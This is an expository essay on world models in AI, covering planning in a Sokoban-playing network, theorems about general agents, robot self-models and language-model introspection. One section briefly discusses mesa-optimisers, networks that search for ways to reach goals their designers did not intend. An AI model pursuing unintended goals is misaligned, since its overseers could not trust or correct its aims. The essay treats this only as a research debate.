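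For the player's own routes, the network solved the level by the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer the researchers edited. For box routes, it did so in 56% to 81%. Edits with random patterns of about the same size succeeded about 30% of the time for the player's routes and between 4% and 32% of the time for box routes, though the results varied a lot between patterns. In the examples the researchers drew, the whole decoded plan switched to the long route after the edit.

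Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study shows that how well a route can be decoded from a network can be a poor guide to how much the network uses it. On difficult standard levels, decoding scored 86 out of 100 for the boxes' routes and 72 for the player's. But editing a box's route changed its direction as intended in 49% of cases, while editing the player's route worked in only 7%.

The low figure for the player's routes seems to conflict with Bush and colleagues' success. A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), offers a likely explanation. The player's route matters only when the player isn't pushing a box, and Bush and colleagues had designed levels with a long walk before the first push.

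When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually recovered by forming a better plan and following it. It also tended not to follow edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. This looks as if the network was checking the plan, but the researchers warn that they edited only one square at a time, so information on other squares may have contradicted the edit.

### How the plan grows

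Taufeeque and colleagues explained the mechanism in more detail in a 2025 study. The three layers hold 96 numbers for every square, and each number plays the same role on every square. They worked out the role of most of these numbers by inspection. A high value of one number, for example, means that a box on this square will go right. They found that 59 of the numbers store routes. When they erased what those 59 carried over from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 11%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen route numbers cut it by 41%.

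Fixed connections between neighbouring squares extend the routes. If the plan is to push a box right from one square, a connection raises the "right" number on the next square, where the box would land. The connections therefore encode the effect of each push, so they are part of what engineers call a transition model.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same connections carry these back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. When two routes start from the same square in different directions, they suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

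The network loses points for each step, but the routes it stores contain no record of their length. It usually takes a short route because short routes connect to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They also made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, which kept long routes stable. The network then solved a level on a 40 × 40 grid, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids.

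The researchers were at first unsure whether to call this process a search. The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare several plans and choose the best. The researchers found no number that represented the value of a plan, and the time the network needed on a level was unrelated to the number of positions a standard search program would examine. The 2025 paper likens the strength of a route to such a value and says that the network does plan internally. The two views are compatible if the network compares pieces of routes rather than complete solutions.

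Training evidently taught the network to accept a small penalty in exchange for more computing time. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which loses points and makes no progress. In the 2024 study, the decoded plan grew by about two squares per step during these circles, compared with about 1.4 at comparable times outside them. When the researchers made the network wait six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

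### What a general agent's choices reveal

These studies mostly concern one type of network and one game, although Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in a different kind of network. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, however it was trained, so learning a model from reward alone is not peculiar to Sokoban.

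The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent always knows the current state and never chooses at random. A goal is a list of n sub-goals to achieve in order, where n is the goal's depth. A sub-goal might be to reach a state eventually or on the next step. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as "fix the machine or fetch an engineer".

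No real agent is perfect, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as a perfect one.

The proof uses either-or goals to infer a probability from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens with probability 0.3 on each push. A researcher who doesn't know this number tells the robot to push the door ten times and gives it two ways to succeed. It can turn left first and have the door open at most r times, or turn right first and have it open more than r times. A perfect robot picks the option more likely to succeed.

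If r is 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, so the robot turns right. If r is 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65%, so it turns left. From this switch, the researcher can work out that the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. The robot never states a probability, but it can't choose well without taking one into account. Similarly, the guests' bets in Wentworth's mountain hut meant the caretaker's notes had to carry probabilities.

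By repeating this for every transition, the researcher gets an estimate P̂ of each probability. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P = 0.5, a perfect agent (δ = 0) that can handle goals of depth 51 gives an error of at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. If δ is 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/25), or about 0.14. A goal of depth 51 consists of the opening move and two sub-goals for each of 25 pushes at the door. A researcher who pushed the door 25 times and counted would also get a standard error of 0.1.

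The bound is much less informative about rare events. With P = 0.01, δ = 0 and n = 51, the error can be as large as 0.02, which is twice the probability itself. The agent could have learned that such an event never happens and still meet the theorem's conditions.

A second theorem shows why the goals must extend beyond a single step. An agent that cares only about the next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It would press the better of two buttons whether that button worked 60% or 95% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices give no useful bound on the probabilities.

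The researchers also tested the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. But the recovered models' average error was low, and it shrank with goal depth at about the rate the theorem gives for better agents.

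### Extensions and a limit

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions, so that it also covers agents that sense only part of their environment or choose at random. Randomness makes an agent's world model harder to infer from its choices. With P = 0.5, a perfect agent and 25 pushes, the error bound is about 0.18 for random agents instead of 0.1.

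The failure rate δ also has to be below one half for a random agent. A robot that tossed a coin at the sticky door to decide which way to turn would succeed half the time, whatever the door's probability. It would always do at least half as well as a perfect robot, but its choices would reveal nothing about that probability. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed, because goals with only two alternatives are enough.

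In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any agents meet the theorem's main condition. They consider agents that choose actions by a fixed rule based on the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 100%, an imperfect agent of this kind will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal. Small errors multiply, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 500 independent stages achieves less than 1% of the best possible success over all of them.

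This weakens Richens and colleagues' conclusion that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Lu and colleagues' proof implies that few agents other than perfect ones could fit that description. The theorem still applies to any agent that meets the condition up to some fixed depth.

Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time instead. An agent that is good at logging in to a website may model that step accurately but be completely wrong about pages it never needs. Their error bound for a single transition shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n, except for a part that depends only on the failure rate. The researcher must know the transition's true probability in advance, so the test can confirm what an agent knows but can't be used to discover facts about the environment.

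### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and present this as an answer to Brooks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which introduces a language model that simulates environments for AI agents, cites the result as showing that world models are necessary, not merely useful. But the theorem proves that somebody could extract a model from the agent's choices, not that the agent itself uses one.

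In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for an intelligent speaker in a typed conversation of limited length. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever the other person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints its next line. Its answers are as good as a person's, but Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

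The theorem would also apply to a large enough lookup table, because it treats an agent only as a rule that maps histories and goals to actions. A table covering every possible goal would be enormous. The test environment has 100 combinations of state and action, so a single sub-goal could be defined by any of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) sets of them.

But the proof needs only the either-or goals. The test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, and with 25 pushes for each, the researcher has to ask 25 questions per transition. A table of 50,000 answers would be enough, plus 400 entries giving the action to take to get from any state to any other. An outsider could recover every probability from this table to the accuracy the theorem guarantees. Yet the machine would only look up "left" or "right" and then keep pushing the door, without ever predicting the result of an action.

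Richens and colleagues acknowledge the gap, writing that the theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". They do have a good answer to the objection that a researcher could read a model into anything. A person can always attribute some beliefs to an agent that acts at random, but the theorem recovers the environment's true probabilities, which it can't do from an agent that doesn't achieve its goals. This is a much stronger result than the good regulator theorem, under which even the fixed golf putter counts as a model.

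They could also say that somebody had to fill in the table, and that the programmers needed either the probabilities or a great deal of trial and error to choose the right answers. This is true, so using a table doesn't avoid the work of learning about the world. But the modelling happened while the table was being made, much as past selection shaped an eagle's lens.

The best argument that the agent uses a model is the size of the full table. A real agent has limited memory, so it can't store answers to 10³⁰ goals and must compute them from something smaller. A list of 2,000 probabilities and a method of planning would be small enough. A very general agent therefore plausibly uses a model, but the theorem doesn't prove this, because it places no limit on the agent's size. Other compact methods, such as the stored forecasts that some researchers attribute to the rat's hippocampus, might also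 work for many goals.

Richens and colleagues also argue that defining a world model by how an agent responds to edits risks circularity, because an agent that adapts correctly to an edit must already have a causal model. That objection would be fair if researchers assumed that the agent adapts, but Bush and colleagues tested whether it does. The test can fail, and it mostly did for the player's routes on difficult levels. The theorem's method has the advantage of needing only the agent's choices, so it works even when a company keeps its network secret.

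Language models sometimes hold information that they don't use. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three fairly small models on 5 × 5 mazes where they could see only adjacent squares. The models often went back and forth between the same squares. The researchers trained a probe to estimate, from a model's internal activity, how good each of the four moves was. In 34% to 58% of positions, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The opposite happened in fewer than 2%.

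This result calls for some caution, because the researchers trained the probe on the correct answers to 1,200 mazes, while the models had no training for this task. The probe may interpret the activity better than the rest of the model does. But the theorem also relies on an outside algorithm to do the interpreting. Pushing the activity in the direction that the probe reads had little consistent effect on the models' choices. Changes modelled on how the activity naturally varies with the value of a move worked better, raising one model's average score in a simulated web shop from 0.36 to 0.45.

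### Whether training favours search

The remaining question is how often training produces a network that plans rather than one that relies on rules of thumb. AI safety researchers have argued about this because a network that searches for ways to reach a goal, which they call a mesa-optimiser, might pursue a goal that its designers didn't intend. One argument that training favours mesa-optimisers is that it tends to favour simple solutions, and a program that tries routes until one works is far shorter than a list of the right moves for every level.

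The 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* replies that a short program can still take a lot of computation to run. The usual training method adjusts a network whose size and amount of computation per output are fixed. Search takes up computation and memory that the network could use for better rules of thumb. Human programmers like search because it is easy to write down, and evolution may have favoured it because a genome can hold little information, but neither reason applies to a network with billions of adjustable numbers.

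Wentworth objected that the essay's idea of search is too narrow. He uses "search" to mean any general method that takes a problem and returns a good solution. Such a method can use analogies and split a problem into parts, without checking thousands of options. When a reader complained that this would include look-up tables, he answered that it excludes methods that work only on a few problems.

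The Sokoban network supports parts of both arguments. The essay itself allows that training may produce search in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, and Sokoban levels are similar. So the network is weak evidence about tasks where rules of thumb work well. The essay is also right that search takes extra computation, as the player's circling at the start of a level shows. But the network searches efficiently, because it extends many routes at once and erases the bad ones without examining complete solutions. If other networks can learn similarly efficient methods, the computation that search requires may seldom be a serious obstacle.

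### What kind of model the network has

The network's connections encode the effect of a push on any square. The network uses them to try out routes before it moves a box, even in levels it has never seen. It therefore has a simulator, although a narrow one that finds routes but can't answer other questions about the game. It also stores where its own player will walk, which is a self-model only in a minimal sense. Nobody has shown that it represents its own abilities, such as which levels are too hard for it.

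This is one of the best cases so far for Craik's followers, because a model appeared although nobody built one in or rewarded the network for making predictions. Simon and Campbell could point out that the network produces many partial routes and discards most of them, which is trial and error inside a simulator. Brooks's advice to rely on sensing helps little here. The network sees the whole board before every move, but the board doesn't show which push will make the level impossible fifty steps later.

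The view that models exist only in an observer's description does not easily explain the editing experiments, in which researchers changed a few numbers on particular squares and sent a box along a route they had chosen in advance. This view is more convincing for the table that answers the either-or questions, because that table is a fitted response and its probabilities appear only when someone outside calculates them.

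## Robots and language models that model themselves

The Sokoban network could plan with little information about the player, because the player always fills one square and moves one square at a time. A robot's body can change, which alters the effects of its actions. The command "push down with the left front leg" raises the robot's shoulder if the leg is whole but does very little if the lower half has broken off. In model-based learning, the probability p(next state | state, action) therefore depends on the robot's body as well as its surroundings. A planner that predicts the effects of its actions needs information about its own body, and has to revise that information when the body changes.

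A robot's planner might mix information about the robot's body with everything else it has learned, which causes no trouble until something goes wrong. If the robot suddenly covers half its usual distance, the floor may have become slippery or a leg may have broken, and these call for different gaits. A planner that represents the body separately can test one explanation against the other.

A self-model of this kind doesn't amount to self-awareness. A car's parking computer stores the car's length and turning circle, and nobody thinks the car is aware of itself. In the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's theory, the feeling of being someone comes from a conscious self-model that its owner can't recognise as a model, much as a person looking through a clean window sees the garden and not the glass. He concludes that there is only the experience of being a self, and *The Problem With Metzinger*,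 a critical essay, quotes his claim that "no one ever was or had a self." None of the experiments below tests for consciousness, so they concern only self-models in the plainer sense.

### A robot that works out its own shape

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that starts without a description of how its parts fit together. It has eight motorised joints and two sensors that measure how far its body tilts.

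The robot first makes an arbitrary movement and records the resulting tilt. A program then searches for bodies that would have tilted the same way. Each candidate is a small simulated robot with eight limbs in some arrangement, and the program keeps 15 because many bodies could produce the same tilt.

Next, the program looks for the most informative movement by simulating possible movements on all 15 candidates and picking the one on which their predictions disagree most. Suppose some candidates have a long right leg and others a short one. A movement that keeps the right leg in the air would tilt them all alike, so it wouldn't help distinguish them. Pressing the leg down might tilt the first group by 20 degrees and the second by 5, so the real robot's tilt would be strong evidence against one group. The robot makes the chosen movement, the program revises its candidates to fit all the data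 so far, and the cycle repeats.

After 16 movements and about 260,000 simulations, the program takes its most accurate candidate self-model and uses it to search for a way to move forward. The real robot then performs the movement the program found. Its sensors have measured only tilt, but the self-model can also predict distance traveled.

To test whether choosing the movements mattered, the researchers compared this method with two that used 16 random movements, running each method 30 times. The robot that chose its movements found the correct arrangement of limbs 13 times, and the other two found it 7 and 8 times. More than half of the runs with chosen movements still produced the wrong arrangement. The robot has no blueprint to check its model against, but candidates that disagreed with one another also tended to be less accurate (a correlation of 0.43), so the researchers continued with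 the run whose candidates agreed most.

The program developed 30 gaits from that model. The real robot didn't travel exactly the predicted distances, but the gaits generally moved it forward, unlike random movements.

The researchers then shortened one of the legs to 9.7 centimetres. The program started again from its old model, and this time it could change the lengths of the limbs but not their arrangement. After another 16 movements, its estimate of the damaged leg's length was wrong by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 for the methods with random movements. With the revised model, the program worked out a different gait, and the robot moved forward again.

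Bongard told Scientific American that a damaged planetary rover couldn't recover by trying hundreds of thousands of movements, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. Popper's point about letting our hypotheses die in our place also applies to the rover, which nobody can repair.

### Recovery without a diagnosis

A damaged robot can also recover without finding out what is wrong with it. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built a six-legged robot with 18 motors. Its gait depends on 36 numbers, each with 21 possible values, which makes about 4 × 10⁴⁷ gaits. That is too many to search at random, so the researchers prepared a store of good ones in advance.

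The program sorted gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. With five levels for each of six legs, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 types. The program took a stored gait, changed some of its numbers at random, and ran it for five seconds in a simulation of the undamaged robot. It stored the new gait if it was the first of its type or faster than the stored gait of that type. After 40 million of these trials, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the program had stored about 13,000 gaits with their simulated speeds.

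When the real robot slows down, it tries a promising gait from the store, measures its speed and corrects its expectations. After a single test, the correction is roughly

expected speed = simulated speed + similarity × (measured speed − simulated speed),

where similarity is 1 for the tested gait itself and near 0 for a very different one. Suppose the simulation predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait that relies on a missing leg, and the robot manages only 0.05. The expected speed of a gait with a similarity of 0.8 falls by 0.20, say from 0.28 to 0.08. A gait that hardly uses that leg keeps its expected 0.24, so it is a good one to try next. The search stops when a tested gait reaches 90% of the best speed still expected from any gait in the store.

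The researchers tested the robot with one leg shortened, one leg unpowered, one leg removed, and two legs removed. It typically recovered in eight trials and 66 seconds. Its new gaits reached 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for a standard hand-designed gait on the same damaged robot.

Most of the performance of Cully and colleagues' "Intelligent Trial and Error" method comes from its stored gaits. In simulated tests with one leg missing, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second after 17 trials, and picking stored gaits at random reached 0.21. Searching all 36 numbers that define a gait, without the store, reached 0.04, which is not a working gait, and only 0.08 after 150 trials.

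So this robot relied on a simulation of its body too, although engineers wrote the simulation and the robot only inherited the results.

| | Four-legged robot | Six-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge of its body | Possible parts, but not their arrangement | A complete simulation of the intact body |
| Simulations before the damage | About 260,000 to find its shape, plus a search for a gait | 40 million |
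| Real trials after the damage | 16 short movements | About 8 five-second walks |
| Simulations after the damage | About 300,000 to revise its shape, plus a search for a gait | None |
| Finds out what broke | Yes, approximately | No |

The trial counts can't be compared fairly, because the robots had different bodies and started with different knowledge. The six-legged robot's method is quicker once the damage has happened, but it can only find what somebody stored beforehand. Cully and colleagues found this limit in tests with a robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. The arm succeeded every time under 12 of 14 kinds of damage. Under the other two it succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs, because the positions it needed were not in the store.

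### Learning a body from video

Both robots depended on somebody's description of what a body could be like. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson tried to rely less on such a description. As a robot arm with four joints moved through thousands of positions, an ordinary camera photographed each one.

The researchers trained a small neural network on these pictures. Given a point in space and a set of joint angles, the network outputs two numbers: how likely it is that the arm occupies the point, and whether the camera could see it there. To predict a pixel, the program follows the camera's line of sight, multiplies the two numbers at each point along it, and adds up the products. The predicted pixels form a silhouette of the arm, and training adjusts the network until its silhouettes match the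 real ones.

The network can then make predictions about positions the arm has never taken. A program made the arm draw a spiral in the air by searching for joint angles that put the predicted tip on each point of the curve. To reach a target past an obstacle, it rejected any position in which the predicted arm overlapped the obstacle. When the researchers replaced a straight section of the arm with a bent one, the predictions no longer matched the pictures. Further training on pictures of the bent arm corrected the model.

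The flexibility required more data. The training set had about 10,000 pictures, whereas the four-legged robot made 16 movements. The researchers also told the program where the camera and any obstacles were, and built the rotation of the first two joints into the network.

Hu and colleagues compare the set-up to a person learning from a mirror. But the robot was the only thing moving in front of a plain background, so it did not have to discover that the body it saw was its own, as an animal at a mirror does. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) addresses that harder problem by matching what a robot sees with what it senses in its own joints.

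### Predicting one's own answers

A language model has no body, but a self-model could represent its abilities and habits. Testing for such a self-model is difficult because the human writing used to train a language model includes a lot about what language models are like. The model could therefore describe itself correctly without any access to its own workings, as a person might describe their liver from a textbook.

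Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tried to get around this by comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. They asked, for example, what the second letter of the first model's answer would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If that model would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

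Models did badly at predicting their own behaviour without training. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same kind and number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. In the reverse experiment, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Larger training sets hardly improved a model's predictions of the other model.

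In a further test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. Its predictions about itself partly shifted too, matching its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although the researchers had not trained it on predictions about the new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the model runs itself, working out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then taking the second letter. This would explain why it failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story it would write, since it can't compose a whole story before writing its first word. If they are right, the language model hardly needs a model of itself because it can run itself instead, just as Brooks's robots hardly needed a map.

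The advantage also disappears in some tests. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" (74.5% against 76.5%). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two 8-billion-parameter models, using claims about their behaviour, and found that the outside model did just as well. Size may partly explain this result. Those models are much smaller than Llama 70B, and GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the 2024 study, had an advantage of less than one point.

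*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models, without extra training, on ordinary grammar. The researchers asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical and compared its answers with the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. The answers agreed with the model's own probabilities no better than with those of other models. Model size is a less likely explanation for this result because the task involved ordinary grammar.

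*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had models predict how often they would show various behaviours. Even when a model could see the exact test questions, its predictions correlated with the results at only 0.24. When it was given a record of its past behaviour instead, the correlation was 0.19. An outside model that read the same record did better than the model itself, with a correlation of 0.28.

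### Inserting a concept into a model's activity

Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reports a more direct test that he ran at Anthropic in 2025. He changed something inside a model and asked it whether it had detected the change, instead of asking about its habits.

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. Lindsey got the pattern for a word such as "bread" by recording these numbers as the model was about to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activity, added the pattern at one layer, and asked whether the model detected anything.

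The form of the question matters because an injection that merely pushes a model towards the word "love" could make it output "I am thinking about love" without registering anything about itself. To report that it detects an injected thought before it has mentioned the word, the model seems to need some internal sign that its activity is unusual. Lindsey says he hasn't found this sign directly.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models, noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models claimed to detect one. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and strong ones took over the response. In one case, after an injection of "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

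In another experiment, closer to everyday use, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the text as if Opus 4.1 had written it, and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before that word appeared, the model accepted the word as its own. This suggests that the model was comparing the word with its earlier activity, not only judging whether the word fitted the conversation.

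One objection is that an injection might make a model more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions whose answer is no, and Opus 4.1 kept saying no. Smaller models failed the same check in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), where injections pushed them towards yes even on questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

Lederman and Mahowald raise a different problem in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). They reproduced the effect in open models but concluded that the models detect that something has happened without detecting what. Lindsey had seen a hint of this when Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials with meaningless random patterns. The words it named in those trials followed no discernible pattern.

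Training can greatly improve detection. *Steering Awareness* (2025) taught it to much smaller models, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) reports rates of up to 95.5% for detecting an injection and 71.2% for naming it after such training. Models may also register more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) got a 32-billion-parameter model to detect 39.9% of concepts injected earlier in the conversation, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

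Researchers still dispute whether any of this counts as introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that to introspect, a model must have information about itself that outsiders lack, and must monitor its own processing instead of just reporting a result. They found that models confuse tampering with their internal activity with changes to the text they are reading. They also discuss an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices based on random preferences, then asked them to state those preferences. After more training, the reports correlated with the true preferences at about 0.75. Other models couldn't have guessed the preferences from common sense, but the training may have stored a fact about them that the model then recited.

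Shiller (2026) reran a year's worth of these experiments on many models in *LLM Introspection* and called the results "fairly messy". He thinks other explanations account for much of the apparent introspection in open models, and that companies with stronger models now have to show that theirs are different. That seems fair. Lindsey's controls protect his result from the bias towards answering yes, but outsiders can't inject concepts into Claude to check it.

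### Knowing what one can do

The most useful part of a self-model for a planner is probably an estimate of its own abilities. Variengien (2026) found in *LLMs don't know who they are* that leading language models estimate their abilities badly. In his quick tests, models without instructions from the developer could identify their company's model family but not their version. Recent models underrated themselves. Claude Fable 5.2, among the strongest public models, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 predicted similar scores for themselves on an index of general capability. The models barely changed their estimates when Variengien let them browse the web and run code to test themselves.

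The four-legged robot revised its self-model after 16 movements because its designers gave it a model to revise and a procedure for revising it. Language models are not designed with either. Variengien suspects that a language model's picture of itself comes mostly from what people wrote about earlier models.

On the four-step scale, the four-legged robot and the camera-trained arm have self-models, since they can predict how their bodies would behave in positions they have never taken. The six-legged robot's store is a narrower self-model that predicts only the speed of a gait. To detect an injected concept, a language model needs only a tracking state that follows its own activity instead of its surroundings. Language models that predict the next word or two of their own output do simulate themselves, but only over that short span.

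The four-legged robot is an excellent illustration of Craik's view, because it carries a small-scale model of its own body and tries out gaits on it. Campbell could answer that the robot found this model by generating candidates and discarding those that fitted badly. Both descriptions are accurate. Bongard and colleagues agree with Brooks that simple, robust behaviour doesn't require a model, but they argue that higher animals need one because their senses are often too slow to guide fast movements.

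These cases give little support to the view that a model exists only in an observer's description. Bongard and colleagues chose simulated bodies over a neural network for the robot's model of itself, partly so that anyone could inspect the model and see whether it was right. A language model has no such picture to inspect, and in Lindsey's experiments another language model judged whether each answer counted as a success.

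## Language models: a model of the world or a model of text?

Language models learn mostly from text, and their picture of themselves also seems to come largely from what people have written. Researchers disagree about whether a system can learn how the world works from text, or only how people write about it.

### What predicting the next word can teach

Developers first train a language model to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is one bit if p is 1/2 and three bits if p is 1/8. The program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.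 The procedure uses only text, but some text is hard to predict without knowing about the world. Suppose Anna puts her keys in a drawer and goes out, and Ben moves them to a shelf. To predict where Anna will look, it helps to represent both where the keys are and where she thinks they are. But a model might do nearly as well by using the pattern that characters usually look where they left things. Both methods lower the penalty, so a model could learn either one.

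Zhu points out that one kind of training can teach several things at once, depending on the text. A record of somebody working at a computer contains the situation so far (h), a command (a) and the computer's response (o). The probability of the command and response splits into two parts:

p(a, o | h) = p(a | h) × p(o | h, a).

Predicting the command teaches the model what a person would do, but a model-based learner needs to know what the command leads to, and the model learns this by predicting the response.

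### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*) that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In his view, the people who wrote the text have models of the world, but a system doesn't acquire one just by copying what they say. He regards the next token as an action, the thing the model ought to say, rather than the world's response to an action.

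Patel objected that a language model gives a sensible forecast when asked what a user is likely to say next. Sutton agreed that it would answer well but denied that the answer was a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model wouldn't be surprised if the user said something else. He used "surprise" to mean a correction. For example, a rat that finds no food where it expected some lowers its estimate of that place. A language model in use doesn't change in this way.

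Sutton also said that language models have no goal. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he doesn't count predicting tokens as a goal because the predictions don't influence the tokens that arrive. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say. He concluded that what a model learns from text can't even serve as prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth and here there is no truth to guess at.

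The claim that the next token is always an action seems too strong. In the computer record, the machine produces the response, so a model that predicts it well has predicted what happened. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a language model that simulates environments for AI agents, is built for this kind of prediction.

A better version of Sutton's worry is that people choose their actions for reasons that the text may leave out. Suppose a drug halves the risk of death, but doctors give it only to their sickest patients, whose risk would otherwise be 60%. Then 30% of the treated patients die, compared with, say, 10% of the others. A system that learns only to predict such records will associate the drug with a higher risk of death. The example illustrates Pearl's distinction between P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)). A system that could try the drug on randomly chosen patients would avoid the problem.

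### Patel's reply

Patel answered at more length in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He thinks Sutton treats imitation and learning from experience as rivals, when imitation can prepare a system to learn from experience. His example is Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from records of human games, and its successor AlphaZero started without them. AlphaZero was better, but both were far stronger than any human, so learning from people first didn't stop AlphaGo from surpassing them.

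The same goes for language models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers rewarded them for solving problems with checkable answers, which gave them a goal and a ground truth. Patel argues that this training couldn't have started from scratch, because a program that outputs random characters would almost never produce a correct solution and so would have almost no rewards to learn from.

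He thinks it is mostly a semantic question whether to call the starting point a world model or a model of humans. He also complains that Sutton's usage defines a world model by the process meant to build it rather than by what it can do.

Patel also conceded that a reward at the end of a task gives the model at most one bit of information, whether it succeeded, even though the attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Animals learn from everything they notice along the way. He accepted that today's models cannot keep learning during use the way animals do.

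His reply is strongest on goals, since nearly all current models are trained partly by reward. It is weaker on surprise. A model that reads an unexpected error message will usually try something else, so it responds to surprises within one conversation. But it starts the next conversation with the same weights.

### What Sutton has said since

Sutton has since put more weight on this last point. In July 2026, he left John Carmack's company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed, co-founders of the new company, Oak Lab, argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. Any agent's knowledge must therefore be a rough approximation suited to the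 part of the world the agent is in, and must change when the agent moves on.

Sutton objects that a language model interacts with people all day, yet "the weights never change". Javed mentions the code editor Cursor as an exception, because its developers regularly update its autocomplete model with data from many users. He considers this a real but inefficient form of continual learning. Sutton also calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, and estimates that the skilful use of language makes up about 20 or 25 percent of intelligence.

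In the same interview, Javed says that nobody in the field has built a system that learns a model and then plans with it, though he admits there may be a counterexample. The Sokoban network and DeepMind's MuZero are both counterexamples. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned to predict what mattered in chess, Go and Atari games without being given the rules, and searched ahead using those predictions. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

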